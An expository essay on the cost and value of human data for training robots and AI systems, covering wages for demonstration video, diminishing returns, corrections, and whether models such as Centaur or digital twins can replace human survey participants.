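Group scenarios cost more per data point. In the experiment behind *HCMD-zero* (2022), groups of four played two versions of a game in which they chose how much to contribute, then voted for the version they preferred. Over seven rounds of data collection, 1,656 people took part, earning an average of $18 an hour. The study cost about $40,000, which is $24 per person and almost $100 per group.

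A flat fee can also make hourly wages uneven. Wojtowicz and colleagues paid $3.75 to everyone who made 20 choices in their study of editable preferences. People typically took 14 minutes over moral dilemmas and 10 over films, so the fee came to about $16 an hour for dilemmas and $23 for films.

### What companies pay for in 2026

Robot developers are buying large amounts of video of people doing chores. Dawn (2026) describes a woman in Chennai who earns 250 rupees, just over $2, an hour for filming her housework with a phone strapped to her head. Market workers in Bengaluru initially received 300 rupees an hour, according to *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Newslaundry, 2026). A tailor there said the company had told her that a robot might one day take over her job. Some of the filming takes place in constructed scenarios, such as the fake, fully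 furnished apartment rooms at a studio run by Objectways (Business Report, 2026). *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) reports that in the United States, a staffing app best known for supplying line cooks now also pays people to record chores.

The largest figures come from companies that sell the data. Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, reports that Memories.ai, a San Francisco startup, says it recorded more than a million hours of first-person video in one month and wants more than ten million by March 2027. The company also says three of the top five AI labs are customers, but won't name them. At the Chennai rate, ten million hours would cost more than $20 million in pay alone. Memories.ai has raised $16 million, so it would need substantial sales or lower pay to reach its target. Figure, which makes humanoid robots,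 pays people directly to record everyday tasks.

Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026), in *HubEgo-100K*, describe 10,124 hours of video that their company, Hub Labs, lets anyone use for free, even commercially. It shows 12,227 people at work in trades such as sewing and watch repair. Half of them recorded 21 minutes or less. Buyers who can download this much ordinary footage have less reason to pay for more, unless the paid footage shows something the free collections lack.

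Teleoperators, who control a robot remotely while it records, are more expensive because each one needs a robot. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) adds that the controls are clumsy and that, as he understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful. The well-known DROID dataset contains 350 hours of robot data that 50 people collected over 12 months, an average of seven hours each.

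Collecting demonstrations with a robot is also slow. Amirian and colleagues cite a study in which people produced 1,400 demonstrations an hour with their own hands and 135 with a robot. If an operator earns $20 an hour and the robot costs another $10 an hour, a demonstration costs 1.4 cents by hand and 22 cents by robot. The speed gap was smaller in *HumanScale* (2026), where 100 hours produced about 45,000 recordings of people and 8,000 of robots.

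Cheap video can't fully replace robot data, because a human hand moves differently from a gripper. In the study that collected 1,400 demonstrations an hour, two hours of robot data plus one hour of human data worked better than three hours of robot data alone. But in another study that Amirian and colleagues review, performance fell when the share of human data was too high.

Demonstrations of office work can cost far more, because the demonstrators are professionals. At an assumed $100 an hour, 50 demonstrations of a two-hour task would cost $10,000, not including the cost of checking them. Companies can avoid much of this cost by recording work that someone is already paying for, as Meta did with its staff, or by collecting finished work, as OpenAI reportedly did when it asked contractors for files from previous jobs.

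### Making paid play go further

A little paid data can make free data useful. OpenAI showed this with Minecraft in 2022, using a method called Video PreTraining. People played while software recorded the screen and their inputs. A model learned from these recordings to infer the inputs from the screen alone, and then labelled videos that came without recorded inputs.

*MOBA-VL* (2026) applies the method to the game Honor of Kings. The researchers recorded about 1,000 minutes of play, which would cost roughly $320 at a wage of $19.46 an hour. They used these recordings to label 24 hours of livestreams, and after cleaning had more than 2,000 minutes of training data altogether. *ZETA* (2026) describes about 4,000 hours of directly recorded play in Grand Theft Auto V, which would cost about $78,000 at the same wage. The cheaper method only works if many people have already posted videos of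 the behaviour, so it can't help with scenarios a designer has just invented.

### Why the next response teaches less

Returns diminish in a survey because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many. The table shows this for a dilemma that divides people evenly, assuming each person completes one session of the kidney survey for $4.40.

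| People | Pay | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $440 | 9.8 points |
| 400 | $1,760 | 4.9 points |
| 1,600 | $7,040 | 2.5 points |
| 6,400 | $28,160 | 1.2 points |

Returns often fall in robot learning too, though it has no such simple rule. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to fold clothes. It succeeded 34 percent of the time after 30 hours of demonstrations, 84 percent after 120 hours, and 82 percent after 160 hours.

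Extra data can even make performance worse. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) compares several policies on five simulated tasks and reports that success often did not rise steadily with the number of demonstrations and sometimes fell, perhaps because larger datasets are less consistent. In *FoldNet++* (2026), a robot that had learned to fold T-shirts from simulated data got worse after it was also trained on 1,000 human demonstrations. When the researchers used only the parts of the demonstrations just before each grasp, where the robot usually failed, its actions at that stage became steadier.

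Extra data is sometimes wasted because the learner represents the options badly. When Wojtowicz and colleagues restricted a learner to ten random dimensions, its accuracy levelled off early, whereas with their ten named dimensions it kept improving as people made more choices.

### Adding environments

Demonstrations in new environments usually help more than further demonstrations in the same one. A 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, which Amirian and colleagues summarise, used more than 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers. Performance stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations for each combination of environment and object. With 32 environments and 50 demonstrations in each, the robot succeeded about 90 percent of the time with new objects in new environments. On a pouring task, going from one environment to sixteen raised the score from 0.14 to 0.74, while using four objects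 in each environment instead of one made no difference.

Suppose each new environment costs $200 for travel and preparation, and each demonstration costs $1. Collecting 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments then costs $8,000. The same money would buy 7,800 demonstrations in one environment, but nearly all of them would add no benefit. This may be why buyers want short recordings from thousands of homes, since each person who films at home supplies a new kitchen at no extra cost.

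*Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) reports that adding more kinds of objects also had diminishing returns as performance approached its upper limit, though it reduced the number of demonstrations needed per object.

The evidence that more environments help is mixed. *MolmoB0T* (2026) reports that, in simulation, raising the number of environments had little effect when the total stayed at 50,000 demonstrations. Each environment contained several rooms, so even the smallest set may already have been varied enough. In contrast, *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) reports that going from 10 simulated worlds to 1,000, with the total fixed at 1,000 demonstrations, steadily improved performance in unseen scenes.

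Some results that seem to support variety are hard to interpret. *EgoHumanoid* (2026) reports a score of 57.5 percent for a robot trained on 100 robot demonstrations, and 82.5 percent after adding 300 human demonstrations from three scenes. Part of that gain must come from the human demonstrations themselves, regardless of the number of scenes.

### Adding people

Recording more people helps if the learner has to cope with individual differences. *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with up to 16 people folding clothes in up to 16 scenes. With the total recording time fixed at two hours in a single scene, data from more people led to better predictions of how someone new would move. But when both people and scenes varied, extra people helped less as the number of scenes grew. The study measured errors in predicted movements, so the results don't show whether a robot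 would fold clothes better.

A robot that only has to do a task well may learn better from one good teacher than from several people of mixed ability. Amirian and colleagues cite a study in which 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator led to a higher success rate than 300 from six operators of mixed ability. For moral dilemmas, one respondent is rarely enough, because the designer usually wants to know how people differ.

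### Adding corrections

Corrections can still help after adding ordinary demonstrations no longer does. In *Real2Worlds2Real*, performance levelled off as demonstrations accumulated, and corrections then raised it further, although the corrections came from an AI agent rather than a person.

The human evidence is less direct. Over three rounds of corrections, the clothes-folding robot's success rate rose from 58 percent to 74, 82 and then 93 percent. Xu and colleagues argue that corrections keep helping as returns from demonstrations diminish. However, they started from a version of the robot trained on ten tasks together, not the one that had levelled off at 84 percent. The experiment shows that corrections work, but not how much they would have improved the version that had levelled off.

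Xu and colleagues also directed more corrections to the tasks where the robot was weakest. With ten tasks, their formula divides half of the corrections equally among them and the other half roughly in proportion to how often the robot fails at each. The equal share keeps the robot practising what it can already do.

Each correction takes more of a supervisor's time as the robot improves. At a success rate of 58 percent, a supervisor sees a failure about once every 2.4 attempts. At 93 percent, failures come about once every 14 attempts, so collecting the same number of corrections requires six times as much watching. One person can reduce the time spent per correction by supervising several robots at once.

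Ordinary demonstrations are still worth collecting first. In the Pixel-UMI experiment with boxes and jackets, Liu and colleagues also trained a robot on the corrected attempts without the original human demonstrations. Its average progress was 73 percent, compared with 80 percent for the robot trained on both. But successful attempts would often have been hard to collect without a robot that had first learned from the human demonstrations.

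### When choosing scenarios pays

Choosing scenarios carefully reduces the number of responses needed, but building and running the selection method costs money. Suppose the method costs $5,000 to build and needs a fifth as many responses as random selection, as selecting environments did in its best simulations. The table shows how large a study using random selection would have to be before the method paid for itself.

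| Response | Cost of each | Random responses needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two patients | 7.3 cents | 85,000 |
| Ten minutes in a simulator at $20 an hour | $3.33 | 1,875 |
| Half an hour of a professional's time at $100 an hour | $50 | 125 |

Random selection is therefore reasonable for most surveys. Keswani and colleagues drew most of their pairs of patients at random. Even a short delay can cancel out the benefit of choosing pairs deliberately, because participants are paid while they wait. At $12 an hour, a program that takes a minute to select the next pair costs 20 cents in waiting time, almost three times as much as the answer.

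If each chosen scenario costs more to create than a random one, needing a fifth as many responses can save money only if the extra cost per scenario is less than four times the cost of a response. Spending an extra $500 to rebuild a room for a $50 demonstration would not be worthwhile, but spending an extra $5 to rewrite a case for a professional would be.

A fivefold saving is also optimistic. If random selection needs only 20 percent more responses than careful selection, the break-even point for the professional rises from 125 responses to 600. A designer can run a small pilot with both methods to estimate the saving before paying for a full system.

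### When money is not the constraint

Some data is scarce however much the designer pays, because few people are qualified to provide it. Suppose a country has 100 transplant surgeons, 20 of them agree to help, and each can spare three hours. At two minutes per case, the designer gets 1,800 judgements. Better pay might persuade a few more surgeons, but the country has only 100. Choosing the cases carefully is then worthwhile, even if it costs more than the surgeons' time. The designer can also give simple cases to other doctors and save the surgeons for those that require their expertise.

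Demonstrations of long tasks are hard to collect even when many people are qualified to give them. Fifty demonstrations of a week-long project would take one person about a year. Fifty people could finish in a week, but they might all work differently. Judging long or complicated behaviour is slow too. In a test reported in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (2025), the time people needed to compare traffic simulations grew sharply with the number of road users. The researchers estimated that ranking all their data would take one person 633 days. At $12 an hour and eight hours a day, that would cost about $61,000. They inferred the rankings from existing recordings of traffic instead.

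Designers can sometimes ask people to do only the difficult part of a long task. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a winning entry in a clothes-folding competition, describes software that saves the simulation when a robot gets stuck. A person spends a few seconds freeing the garment, then the robot finishes the job. The simulated robot was hard to control, which unexpectedly limited the method. By the time the tool worked, the robot folded better than its human teacher could through the controls.

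Spending more may not produce a reliable judgement if individual experts are often wrong. Suppose each expert judges a case correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of seven is then right more than 95 percent of the time. If each expert is right only 60 percent of the time, it takes about 65 of them to reach 95 percent. At $50 per judgement, the cost rises from $350 per case to $3,250, and many specialities don't have 65 experts to ask.

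Real experts are rarely independent, since they may share the same training and blind spots. The ethicists who rated drivers judged rule-breaking in opposite ways in text and video. If that reversal is real, hiring more ethicists to read the text would only have made the text result look more certain. Giving people more time may not help either. In the kidney survey, longer response times went with less consistent answers, probably because people spent longest on the cases they found hardest.

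## Can a model of people replace the people?

When experts are scarce or volunteers refuse, a designer might use a model of people instead. The model is trained on behaviour from many past experiments and predicts what people would do in a new one. This avoids losing participants between sessions, and nobody gets hurt if the scenario involves electric shocks.

Several studies described earlier used simulated people to test a learner. The proposal here goes further, because the learner would treat the simulated answers as evidence about real people.

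### Centaur

The best-known attempt at a general model of human choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Its training data, called Psych-101, cover 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments involve gambling, memory, learning and planning, among other things. The researchers rewrote every experiment as plain text so that one language model could train on them all. Each record describes the task, then lists what the participant saw and did at each step.

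The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They left its parameters unchanged and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. They penalised the model for mispredicting what participants did, but not for mispredicting the surrounding text. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

For the main test, the researchers held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment. They scored predictions by average logarithmic loss, where lower is better. The table also shows each loss as the typical probability given to the choice a participant actually made.

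| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

In the familiar experiments, Centaur predicted new participants better than the specialised models in all but one case. The new story replaced spaceships visiting planets with magic carpets. Adding a third option was a milder change than it sounds, because Psych-101 already contained similar choices between two options and between more than three. The reasoning questions came from an American law school entrance exam, which normally offers five answers per question. If these questions did too, giving each answer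 equal probability would have predicted participants' choices about as well as Centaur did.

Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur predicted behaviour well in six further experiments outside its training data, including the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars.

In most of these tests, Centaur received a real participant's earlier choices before predicting the next one. A designer who wants to replace the participant would not have those choices, so the researchers also ran three experiments in which Centaur continued from its own responses. In one, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In another, it reproduced the mixture of two learning strategies found among participants. These experiments are more relevant to replacing people, but Psych-101 already included at least two of the three kinds of task.

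### Does Centaur use the instructions?

A designer creates a new scenario by changing the description, so a model of people is useful only if its predictions depend on the description in the right way. Xie and Zhu questioned whether Centaur's predictions do in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. When they removed crucial information from the instructions, Centaur still predicted choices much better than the specialised models.

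Centaur might have inferred the task from the remaining text. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, therefore removed more of the text from the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. It still beat the specialised models on all four tasks without any instructions, and on two when given only the sequence of choices. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can use these patterns to predict choices without any information about what they mean.

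Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order to always choose J. Centaur kept predicting the participants' actual choices. This result is harder to interpret because the records showed participants choosing other letters, so a good model might predict that they would keep ignoring the order. Centaur did significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so the description affects its predictions somewhat. But its high scores don't show that it would respond correctly to a dilemma without a record of earlier choices.

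Other critics found that Centaur can behave in ways no person could. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (O'Grady, 2025, Science magazine) reports tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues. Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and it could produce reaction times of one millisecond. Bowers also objects that Centaur explains nothing about how people think. That matters less to a designer who only needs predictions, but the test results suggest that Centaur can fail badly outside the conditions of its training.

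### Simulating 1,052 particular people

Another approach is to give a language model detailed information about one person and ask it to answer as that person would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected this information from 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of them about their life story and views on society. The participants then answered surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

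The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers withheld each answer the model had to predict. The table shows how often the model's predictions matched people's answers on the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family.

| Source of the prediction | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
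| Their interview | 69.4% |
| Their interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, using a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by people's own consistency. By that measure, the fourth row scores 92 percent, while giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 percent. The interview and survey together close about two-thirds of the gap between that crude method and people's own consistency.

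The simulations did worse on games with real money. Their average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone and 0.21 for people's own repeated choices. The simulated players chose the option that would earn the most money more often than people did. Adding interviews helped to predict people's survey answers, but not their choices in these games.

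In the five experiments, simulations based on interviews and surveys ranked the effects by size roughly correctly, with a correlation of 0.92, but typically made them 4.9 times too large. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a designer who relied on such an estimate would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

After collecting the data, three of the researchers co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour. Park and colleagues caution that their findings do not establish that simulations can or should replace people.

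### Where simulated participants failed in 2026

The Pew Research Center, which conducts opinion polls, tested digital twins, which are simulated versions of individual people. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) report that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated the differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to another part of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

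These weaknesses may not show up on familiar questions. Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that simulated answers came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models and more data didn't solve the problem. The researchers' company, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. Verasight also reports, in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, a typical error of 8.3 points for synthetic data across 14 races, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. Neither method was very accurate, and 14 races are too few to settle which is better.

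*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) is more encouraging. It measures the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated and real results to match. On new questions, that share was 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4.7 percent for a smaller model trained on past surveys for this kind of simulation. The two models were about equal on opinion surveys of a kind the smaller one had trained on.

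Even accurate digital twins can miss the effect an experiment is designed to detect. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes twins of more than 2,000 people that predicted people's answers 88 percent as accurately as people repeated their own, but reproduced only about half of the experimental effects tested. A twin can match most of a person's answers because most answers don't depend on the detail the experimenter changed. A designer comparing two versions of a dilemma is trying to measure the effect of that detail.

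### Using a model to find what a theory misses

A model of people can also help researchers understand answers people have already given. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) applied this idea to about 15 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

The researchers began with a simple theory in which each character has a value, a group's value is the sum of its members' values, and there are penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. The noisy-choice model turns the difference between the groups into a probability. They also trained a neural network on the same decisions, without specifying how the features should combine. With little data the simple theory predicted better, but with enough data the network did, so people's choices had to contain regularities that the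 theory had missed.

The obvious way to find them is to look at the dilemmas where the theory and the data disagree most. But if f is people's true tendency, g is the theory's prediction and y is the recorded data, then

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + variance of the noise

so a large disagreement may come from the noise. In the dilemma with the largest disagreement, 99.4 percent of 649 participants apparently killed four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 percent did so. The odd result probably reflects a fault in the data, and a researcher who changed the theory to explain it would have made the theory worse.

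Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the theory with the network's predictions, which smooth out such oddities because the network also learns from similar dilemmas. They call this *scientific regret minimisation* because it focuses on errors the theory could have avoided. The largest gaps were in dilemmas between people crossing illegally and animals crossing legally. The theory added up its penalties and often predicted that participants would save the animals, but they usually saved the people. The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals, fitted the theory again and looked for the next gap.

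After four rounds, the theory's accuracy had risen from 75.6 to 76.8 percent, the same as the network's. The gain is small, but every part of the improved theory has a meaning that a person can check. The researchers then tested three of its new predictions in experiments with new participants:

- People saved criminals from being hit instead of a dog less often than they saved other humans.
- They were more lenient towards children crossing illegally by themselves than towards children crossing illegally with an adult.
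- When there was no crossing signal, they gave less benefit of the doubt to characters they valued less, if the car was already heading towards them.

The results largely confirmed all three. The network only suggested where to look, and people supplied both the original data and the final test.

This method normally needs a huge dataset to train the network. Binz and colleagues used Centaur in place of a newly trained network, for an experiment in which fewer than 100 participants chose between products using expert ratings. A language model had proposed that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, in which people followed a reliable expert and chose the product with fewer positive ratings. A new rule that combines the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability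 fitted the human choices as well as Centaur did.

### Scenarios nobody has faced

Designers most need new answers for scenarios unlike any that people have already faced, but nobody has been able to check the model in those scenarios. Testing it on held-back experiments helps, but only covers scenarios that somebody has already run with people. Such tests can show how well a model trained on a task about spaceships predicts people's choices when the task is about magic carpets. They provide much less evidence about how well it would predict choices in a scenario that no ethics committee would have approved.

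Active learning makes this worse because it seeks the most informative questions, which tend to be ones the existing data can't answer. If a model trained on the same data supplies the answers, the learner gains no new information about people, however confident the answers sound. A model trained on other data can add only what those data contain, which excludes any reaction that no one has recorded. Its data also lack responses from people who refused to take part in the original experiments.

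Simulations can also narrow the range of answers. In the study by Park and colleagues, simulated answers based on demographic details varied only 70 percent as much as people's real answers. Using interviews and surveys raised this to 87 percent. Simulated attitudes also followed political ideology too closely. The average correlation was 0.38 even in the better simulations, compared with 0.26 among real people.

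Some of the narrowing in a model's answers comes from rewarding accuracy. Suppose 70 percent of people choose A in a dilemma, and the model can't predict which people will. It gets the most answers right, 70 percent, by always choosing A, but then the minority view never appears. If it instead chooses A at random 70 percent of the time, it reproduces the overall split but matches each person's answer only 58 percent of the time. A designer who cares about disagreement should therefore ask the model for probabilities and compare them with the spread of real answers.

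### Replacing people, screening scenarios and filling gaps

The danger of a wrong prediction depends on what the designer does with it.

| Use | Effect of a wrong prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing people | The error enters the learner's data | Often good on familiar survey questions, poor on games with real money |
| Screening scenarios | The designer may discard a good scenario | Promising for ranking effects, but from few experiments |
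| Filling gaps between human answers | The estimate becomes less precise | Sound statistics, if the human sample is random |

Replacing people with a model is hardest to defend where a mistake would be hard to notice. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes the practice as unreliable, though it sometimes approximates human behaviour. Li and colleagues' earlier results fit this description, since their simulated people substituted well for real people on online articles but not on the ethics of stealing bread. Replacement is easier to defend when a rough answer is enough and people have recently answered similar questions.

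Screening means trying scenarios on a model before showing the best ones to people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated respondents to look for questions that different groups might interpret differently, which a designer can reword. It also describes earlier work in which the results depended on the model used. Only one of the models tested matched the expectation that the wording of a choice affects economists less than other people. The correlation of 0.92 in Park and colleagues' experiments suggests that a model could help to pick the scenarios with the largest effects, but with only five experiments, the true correlation could be as low as 0.2.

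People answer only the scenarios that pass the screen, so their answers can reveal scenarios that the model wrongly favoured but not those it wrongly rejected. If the model rejects a dilemma because it predicts that everyone will agree, and the dilemma would actually divide people, the designer will never find out. Putting a random tenth of the rejected scenarios to people would show how often this happens.

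The designer collects some human answers and uses the model to fill in the rest. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) study several ways of doing this in experiments. In the simplest, the designer measures the model's error on people who did answer, then subtracts that error from its predictions for everyone else. Suppose a model predicts that 70 percent of 10,000 people would choose A. For a random 200 of them, it predicts 68 percent, but only 60 percent choose A. The model's estimate for the sample was 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 8 = 62 percent.

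The correction removes the model's average error whether the model is good or bad, but a good model also makes the estimate more precise. The 200 answers alone have a margin of error of 6.8 points. If the predictions correlate with people's answers at 0.7, combining the two with the best weighting reduces the margin to 4.9 points, as if about 385 people had answered. At a correlation of 0.3, the margin falls only to 6.5 points, as if about 220 people had answered, and the designer might do better to spend the money on a few more participants.

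The same approach works for scenarios. A designer with 1,000 dilemmas could ask people about a random 200 and use the model for the other 800. The correction would make the average over all 1,000 reliable, but the prediction for any single dilemma could still be badly wrong. If the people who answer are all volunteers, the correction matches the model's predictions to volunteers' answers, and the designer still doesn't know what the people who refused would have said.
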